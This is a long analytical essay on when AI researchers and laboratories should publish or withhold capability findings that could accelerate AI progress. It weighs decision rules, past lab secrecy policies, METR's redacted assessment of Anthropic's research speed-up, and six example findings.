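In a simple case, the unknown effects give no reason to prefer either option. Publishing on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday might change which researchers meet, and so eventually who is born, but nobody has any reason to think either day would lead to worse results. The author can treat such effects as cancelling out. In a complex case, such as faster AI progress, there are substantial reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them.

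An author might conclude that any figure for p is only a guess, and that only foreseeable effects should count. The author would ask whether the paper helps attackers, whether it lets others check a result and whether it contains a useful safety method. The author would ignore any effect on when advanced AI arrives, and would publish most capability findings by default.

However, leaving timing out of the formula has the same effect as assuming that the expected harm and gain from speed are equal, which requires p = G/(G + H), or 29% with the earlier figures. An author who claims to have no idea what p is can't justify acting as if it were 29%.

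A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that people should hold definite probabilities even when they know very little, so there is always a best estimate to act on. That seems too confident about p, which many informed people would put anywhere over a wide range. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. If so, the problem is hard to confine to timing, because a foreseeable benefit, such as a safer model next year, also has distant consequences that nobody can predict.

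A more practical response is to use a range. Suppose an author can say only that p is between 20% and 60%. In the expected-value table, a finding with a six-day speed-up is worth publishing for any p below 65%, so the author can publish without narrowing the range. For a one-month speed-up, the threshold is 36%, which lies inside the range, so the author can't decide from the range alone.

### Which rule fits which case

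| Situation | Rule to use |
|---|---|
| The speed-up is small and the paper has other benefits | Expected value, which favours publishing for almost any p |
| The speed-up is large, useful evidence is due by a known date, and rivals are unlikely to publish first | Wait until that date, then decide |
| Several known groups hold the finding | A majority vote, or a guess at how one would go |
| Withholding would cost little, and publishing might do grave harm | Precaution |
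| The speed-up is large, but the plausible values of p fall on both sides of the threshold | Foreseeable effects as a tie-breaker |

The tie-breaker in the last row is weak, and an author should use it only after trying to narrow the range. The hardest case is a large speed-up that only one group knows about, when no useful evidence is expected. That group can't learn anything by holding a vote or waiting, so it has to decide using its best estimates of p, H and G, preferably after showing them to people who disagree about whether AI should arrive sooner.

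## How laboratories and institutes have withheld findings, and what went wrong

Most researchers at a laboratory never make this calculation themselves, because their employer has already decided what they may publish. Since 2018, several organisations have stated in writing that speeding up AI progress is a reason to withhold work, while others have restricted publication for commercial reasons.

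### OpenAI, from the Charter to GPT-4

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, but it didn't explain how to tell whether a paper would contribute to such a race.

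The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

The GPT-4 system card, a companion document about the model's risks, describes what OpenAI called acceleration risk. The company worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial form of the launch would affect this risk. They expected that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

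OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, although its forecasters had predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration. It said that acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent eight months on safety work. It called the forecasting experimental and gave no figure for how much acceleration a longer wait would have prevented, so readers can't judge whether the company was right to go ahead. It also admitted that quiet publicity may do little to limit acceleration when a product lets people do something new.

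Just after the launch, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as strong a reason for the secrecy as competition. He also said the company had been "wrong" to share its research in the past. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeats that remark and mentions another motive for secrecy, which is that disclosing details of a model could expose its developer to lawsuits over copyrighted training data.

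Some of the withheld details leaked. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size, design and training cost. Google announced a comparable model that December, and Anthropic released one the following March, about a year after GPT-4's release. It's unclear how much the missing details slowed these rivals. Cottier's work on GPT-3 suggests that chips and experienced engineers mattered more.

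### Secrecy by default at MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares then led, went much further. In November 2018 he announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. One reason was that research into how intelligence works might also show people how to build more intelligent systems. Soares also wanted researchers to be free to follow an idea without first worrying whether it was safe to share.

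At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Other alignment researchers had seen very little of it, so they couldn't correct it early or learn which approaches to avoid. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues had been told not even to ask what the others were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to go through an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

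Former MIRI staff have since said that they were too cautious. Their silence certainly had drawbacks, and its benefits are hard to identify. MIRI wasn't training frontier models, and if its ideas didn't work, withholding them from those who were slowed nobody down. Someone who thinks the ideas were nearly right could still defend the policy, but outsiders can't check whether they were without seeing them.

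Conjecture, the company whose essay argued against accelerating AI for the sake of alignment, published an internal infohazard policy in 2022. It also worried that leaked ideas about capabilities would bring AGI sooner. The policy sorts information into secret (for named individuals), private (for a defined group), and public. This is better than a rule against asking, because researchers at least know whom they may talk to. Conjecture published the rules but not the work they covered, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy held back anything important.

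### Anthropic's early restraint and Google DeepMind's embargo

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish its capability research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was also careful about demonstrating its models. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't start deploying it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

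This is a fairly pure case of withholding on grounds of speed, since Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public's discovery of such assistants by about half a year at most. Anthropic also didn't stay behind the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its rivals on most common tests.

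Google DeepMind's reason for withholding findings was commercial from the start. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that authors had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

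The newspaper also heard of a blocked paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4. Blocking that kind of paper is a mistake whether or not speeding up AI progress is a harm. A comparison of finished models gives a rival little help in building a better one, but users may learn from it which model is less safe. A company that sets up a review process to protect know-how can easily start using it to protect its reputation.

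### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public case is METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

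METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at about double the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents that range as a confidence interval, but it is a looser judgement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team did not all agree on the central estimate.

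The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

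METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Researchers who work faster may also still have to wait for training runs.

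The 12-fold figure is less absurd than it looks beside a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. Her argument has three steps:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress. If they supply half of it and compute grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
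2. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Each step relies on a simple model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

### What Anthropic cut, and why

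Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose any removals. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers therefore got the conclusion without most of the argument for it. According to Cotra, the missing parts include METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause. Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

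Outside assessments don't always lose this much. Earlier in the year, METR examined the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later study dealt with how a company does its research quickly, and much of the evidence for that would also show others how to do it.

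The case for the cuts is stronger than their critics allow. If the missing evidence would have helped a rival reach the doubled pace three months sooner, the rival would have gained three months of progress at the old rate, several times the 23 days from the 1.3-times training method. But a table of internal test scores would help a rival far less than a description of how Anthropic organises its research agents, and the public doesn't know how much of each Anthropic removed. Every competitor could also learn from the headline that research agents are very valuable, although competitors were already investing heavily in them.

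The cuts make it harder to hold Anthropic to its own safety policy. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. To settle that question, outsiders need some of the evidence Anthropic removed. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) had already argued in September that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement.

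A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also speed up other developers. She accepted that the cuts make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy of the report by December 11. The risk of speeding up AI progress is a weak reason to refuse him, because a parliamentary committee doesn't train models. The report could still leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read it in a closed room.

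### The forms of release

An author whose employer leaves the choice open can publish in full, delay, publish the result without the method, or keep silent. The table shows the effect of each option for the 1.3-times method, assuming that half of the developers who still lack it find it every six months.

| Form | What rivals get | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The method and the evidence for it | About 23 days at first, shrinking as others would have found it anyway |
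| Six-month delay | The same, later | None during the delay, then about 12 days |
| Result without recipe | A reason to look, and perhaps a hint about where | Depends on how far the hint narrows the search |
| Silence | Nothing, unless a product or a departing colleague gives it away | None |

Delaying a paper is most effective when the capability it would speed up is close. A six-month embargo removes the paper's whole effect on a capability four months away, but makes little difference to one three years away. Readers who want to check or teach the method wait six months either way.

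Laboratories now seem to prefer announcing a result without the method, which impresses customers and investors while keeping the method secret. This slows rivals less than its popularity suggests. OpenAI announced o1 this way, and the announcement revealed enough for DeepSeek to catch up in four months. By contrast, if the university group said only that it could save 23% of training compute, rivals would have hundreds of possible methods to investigate, but the statement would also be nearly worthless to everybody else because nobody could check it.

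It is hard for a company to keep findings secret while selling a product that could reveal them. Anthropic could keep quiet about Claude in 2022 because it wasn't selling it. A university group has no product that could reveal its method, but its students will want to describe their work when they look for jobs.

### How restraint fails, and how people notice

The easiest failure to detect is withholding something that others already have. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and held back the full version until November. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, but others can also reproduce findings that were withheld to avoid speeding up AI progress. A laboratory could review its withheld findings every few months and release whatever a competitor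 has published. Without such a review, old findings stay withheld because nobody has a reason to reconsider them.

Announcing that a model is being withheld also attracts attention, as happened with GPT-2. Newspapers ran stories about an AI that was too dangerous to release, and a model that might have interested mainly specialists became famous. OpenAI had good reasons to explain itself, since it wanted other researchers to discuss publication norms. But an author who is worried about speeding up AI progress gains nothing by advertising a powerful finding, and the GPT-3 paper, which was deliberately dull, is a better example to follow.

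A group can take a long time to notice that withholding findings slows its colleagues more than its competitors. At MIRI, the warning signs were that people couldn't ask each other about their work and that research went on for years with almost no outside criticism. A group can test for this by asking who would have used each withheld result. If mostly other alignment researchers would have used it, and no frontier developer would have bothered to read it, the policy is slowing the wrong people.

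A safety reason for withholding findings can also become a commercial one without anyone announcing the change. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't want to advance the rate of AI progress. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's report, gave two reasons for not sharing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. Anthropic then explained the cuts to METR's report by the danger of accelerating "other AI developers", which is a narrower concern than the rate of progress. White's letter gave both that reason and the commercial one, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also defended the cuts on both grounds. Both reasons may be sincere.

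Cases where the motives conflict can help distinguish them. A company that withholds findings to avoid speeding up AI should be willing to show its secrets to people who can't build AI, and should keep them even when selling them would pay, while a company that cares about profit would do the reverse. Legislators have made this harder to observe. Lawfare examined four bills that would require developers to publish their safety plans and warned that the bills' treatment of trade secrets could make them backfire, although it agreed that developers should be able to remove some sensitive details.

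The last failure, a company using what it withholds, is visible in METR's headline figure. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still collecting its evidence. To defend its secrecy as a way of slowing AI down, and not just of keeping a lead, Anthropic would have to show that it also makes less use of what it withholds. Its own rate of progress is the measure to watch for that.

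## Six findings judged under each view

The disagreement about speed matters a great deal for some papers and hardly at all for others. Six kinds of finding cover most of this range, and each has a recent real example.

### The findings and their counterparts

**An architecture that halves training compute.** Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI came close to this in *Olmo Hybrid*. They took a transformer with about 7 billion parameters and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with a modern kind of recurrent layer that can train in parallel. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% less training compute, and matched its prediction error with 35% less. The developers of the Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron models had already built hybrids, so the paper mainly added a careful comparison and a reason for others to switch.

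**A scaling law for a new training method.** Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time finding out how a model's score rises with reinforcement learning. Their curve is

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^k),

where C is compute, M is the compute that delivers half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. With k at 1, tripling compute from M takes the model from half of the possible gain to three quarters. Different methods have different ceilings, and some that look best in small runs end up worse in large ones. The paper also contains a recipe, ScaleRL, so a forecast and a set of instructions came out together.

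**A recipe for training reasoning.** DeepSeek's R1 is still the obvious example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls its training pipeline the de facto reference for this kind of work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same basic structure in the reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3 came out after R1, so its developers could have borrowed the idea, and the similarity doesn't show that others would have arrived at it anyway.

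**An interpretability method that also reveals inefficiencies.** *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each layer of a model changes the information passing through it, then skipped layers to see the effect. Layers in the second half contributed much less and mostly refined the next prediction. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) warns against reading similar measurements as proof that those layers are wasted. Still, *CascadeFormer* (Ahmad, Cao and Yun, 2026) made later layers narrower and produced a model that responded 8.6% faster for the same training budget and about the same quality.

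**An evaluation that shows an unexpected capability.** The nearest recent case is *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can speed up the systems that train and run other models. It also lists changes the agents made, such as Kimi cutting the number of tokens in each small batch from 2,048 to 768 when fine-tuning one model. The public can learn something about recursive self-improvement from the score, while the list is more useful to engineers.

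**A tool that finds and repairs software flaws.** Seven teams built such tools for a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and released them as open source. In the final, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The system also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

### What each view recommends

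The judgments in the table apply to a hypothetical case in which the finder is a research group outside the frontier companies and a dangerous capability is about a year away. In this case, a fairly careful developer leads the field and already has something like any new training method, no developer has paused at AGI (a pause would change Bostrom's advice), and a separate check for misuse has found nothing that rules out publication.

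| Finding | Alignment lag | Cost of delay | Defensive acceleration | Race | Open science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture that halves training cost | Withhold: capability gains more than alignment | Publish: earlier cures | Delay: defenders need a head start | Withhold: rivals catch a careful leader | Publish: anyone can check and use it |
| Scaling law for a new training method | Publish in part: forecast without recipe | Publish: less wasted compute | Publish in part: forecast helps defenders plan | Withhold: small leads may count for more | Publish: universities can't afford the experiments |
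| Recipe for training reasoning | Withhold: large gain, much follow-on work | Publish: better research tools sooner | Delay: helps attack and defence alike | Withhold: rivals get the leader's method | Publish: outsiders can study the training |
| Interpretability method that reveals inefficiencies | Publish in part: method without redesign | Publish: helps safety and efficiency | Publish: oversight gains most | Publish: every developer can use it | Publish: others can test it |
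| Evaluation showing an unexpected capability | Publish in part: result without the agents' tricks | Publish: people can use the capability | Publish in part: warning without instructions | Delay: tell governments before rivals | Publish: outsiders can check it |
| Tool that finds and repairs flaws | Publish: hardly any general speed-up | Publish: safer software sooner | Delay: maintainers go first | Publish: no developer gains a lead | Publish: more people can improve it |

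The verdict is "publish" in 16 of the 30 cells and "withhold" in five. All five are in the first three rows, which cover the findings that most directly help a developer train a better model. The columns for cost of delay and open science have the same verdict in every row, but for different reasons.

Partial publication resolves much of the argument when the warning can be separated from the instructions. An evaluator can report a score and withhold the agents' changes. Khatri and colleagues could have published their curve without ScaleRL, although readers would then have had trouble checking it. An architecture is harder to divide because the same description lets outsiders test it and rivals build it.

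The pessimist is cautious about interpretability more because of what other designers might do than because of Ahmad and colleagues' modest gain. *DepthBench* (2026) finds that newer ways of connecting layers let deep models make better use of their later layers. Such a model can do more steps of work before it writes anything, and pessimists already worry about reasoning they can't read. So a redesign that fixes the inefficiency might also make the model harder to monitor.

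### A split decision: the cheaper architecture

Suppose the group's architecture really does halve the compute needed for a given model. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that is worth

ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years, or 3.3 months.

If three of the five frontier developers adopt it, the average speed-up is 2.0 months. The break-even formula from the discussion of decision rules, with the same invented values (a harm of 10 or a gain of 4 for each month of speed-up, and other benefits worth 1), then gives

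(1/2.0 + 4) / (4 + 10) = 32%.

An author should publish if they think faster progress is less than 32% likely to be harmful. If three authors put that probability at 10%, 40% and 70%, the first publishes and the other two withhold.

The next case changes only the distance to the capability they are worried about. It still assumes that half of the developers still without the method find it every six months. At one year, the speed-up has shrunk to half a month and the threshold has risen to 43%, so the undecided author publishes. That author's verdict changes at about 10 months, and the pessimist's at about 21 months, when only five days of speed-up remain. The optimist always publishes, because with these values anyone below 29% does so however large the speed-up is.

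The pessimist's date is very sensitive to follow-on research. In the example of the 1.3-times method, such research left a lasting gain of about five days, which is almost as much as this pessimist will tolerate. Adding those five days here moves the pessimist's switch from 21 months to more than three years, but the undecided author's only from 10 months to about 13. A halving would presumably inspire more follow-on work than a 1.3-fold gain, and the pessimist might then never publish.

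Very near dates may be an exception in the other direction. If the dangerous capability is four months away, a new architecture may arrive too late to affect it. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, written by a member of the Olmo team, reports that the open software for running such hybrids was so immature that it cancelled the savings during reinforcement learning. It estimates that fixing the software will take another three to six months. A frontier company with its own software might be ready sooner, but it would still have to train a new model.

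The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) describes a design that is 3.1 to 4.1 times as efficient as a standard transformer, but only 1.13 to 1.29 times as efficient as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses just part of its network for each token. Many leading models are already mixture-of-experts models, but Merrill and colleagues compared their hybrid with a standard transformer. If an apparent halving turned out to be a 1.2-fold gain over what frontier developers use, the speed-up would fall from 2.0 months to 16 days and the threshold would rise to 42%. The undecided author would then publish even if the capability were close.

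For someone who cares about the race, the effect of publishing depends on who already has the architecture and how fast others can adopt it. The Interconnects author guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three leading closed models already used recurrent layers. If only the leader uses them, publication gives it nothing and gives its rivals up to 3.3 months, so a rival four months behind could end up about three weeks behind. If nobody has the architecture and everyone can adopt it equally fast, the gap stays the same.

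Merrill and colleagues released their model, code and training logs. Many hybrids were already public, so the release probably sped up progress by far less than two months, and an undecided author could reasonably have done the same. A pessimist could still object that a controlled comparison is what persuades a cautious company to switch.

### Near agreement: the repair tool

A tool that finds and repairs flaws is mostly software wrapped around existing models. If other developers learn enough from it about organising coding agents to gain the equivalent of a 1% saving in training compute, AI progress speeds up by a day and a half, or by about 0.9 days if three of five developers use it. With the other values unchanged, the threshold is above 100%, so all three authors publish.

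The side effect would have to be several times larger to change anyone's decision. The pessimist, who is 70% sure that speed is harmful, would withhold only if it reached about 6% of training compute, and someone certain of the harm would withhold at about 3.5%. Effects that large are possible, but unlikely from a repair tool.

The benefit of publishing is the weaker assumption. The pessimist's verdict would change only if this benefit fell from 1 to about 0.17. It might fall that far if attackers gained nearly as much from the tool as maintainers did, since attackers need only the half that finds flaws. This is why the only people in the table who would delay the tool are supporters of defensive acceleration, who like it best.

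The history of the competition tools shows that releasing code doesn't by itself put a protection into use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven tools were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They built a framework that runs such tools on ordinary machines, moved the winning system onto it, and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. That work probably helped defenders more than the original release did, but it also makes the tools easier for attackers to run.

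Kilian and Ingram point out in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that each new discovery also adds to the maintainers' backlog until somebody writes the repair. Google DeepMind (2025) started cautiously with its repair agent, CodeMender. People checked every patch before sending it to a project, and the company hoped to release the tool later. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* gives selected projects, including Python and cURL, conditional access to its security tool. By contrast, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) announced the open release of a complete system in which seven AI agents write and check patches.

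A head start for maintainers seems sensible if it is short. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. After that, attackers could build much of the same thing from a downloaded model, so a longer delay would mostly inconvenience maintainers who weren't given early access.

### Which estimate decides each case

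If the capability is about a year away or less, the verdict on the architecture depends on the probability that speed is harmful, unless the capability is too close for anyone to adopt the design in time. If it is further away, the verdict depends on the size of the speed-up, which depends mostly on rediscovery and follow-on research.

The judgment on the reasoning recipe depends more on who is ahead. The table assumes that the leader's method reaches its rivals, which is the worst case for a race theorist. DeepSeek was behind OpenAI when it published R1, so a race theorist might have let it publish. A pessimist would give the same answer either way, because R1 set off so much further work.

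The scaling law is harder to judge because nobody can easily convert a forecast into compute saved. Its effect depends on how much developers would otherwise waste on methods that plateau at low performance. Other groups were also close behind. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extended the law within a year by relating it to how well a model had learned to predict text. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found usable laws in two game environments but argued that they won't exist in every environment. This suggests that any one such paper speeds up progress modestly. The race theorist's objection still applies, though, because it concerns making returns to spending visible, and its strength depends on how far ahead the leader is.

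Who is ahead matters again for the unexpected capability, because the news may put pressure on a developer just behind. The judgement on the interpretability method depends on how much its side effect speeds up AI progress. Ahmad and colleagues' design reduced running costs but saved no training compute, which suggests that this speed-up can be very small.

The repair tool and probably most interpretability work speed up AI progress by less than three days, which is too little to justify withholding them under the break-even formula, given the other benefits assumed here. A race theorist may still object because the formula doesn't account for which developers get the finding.
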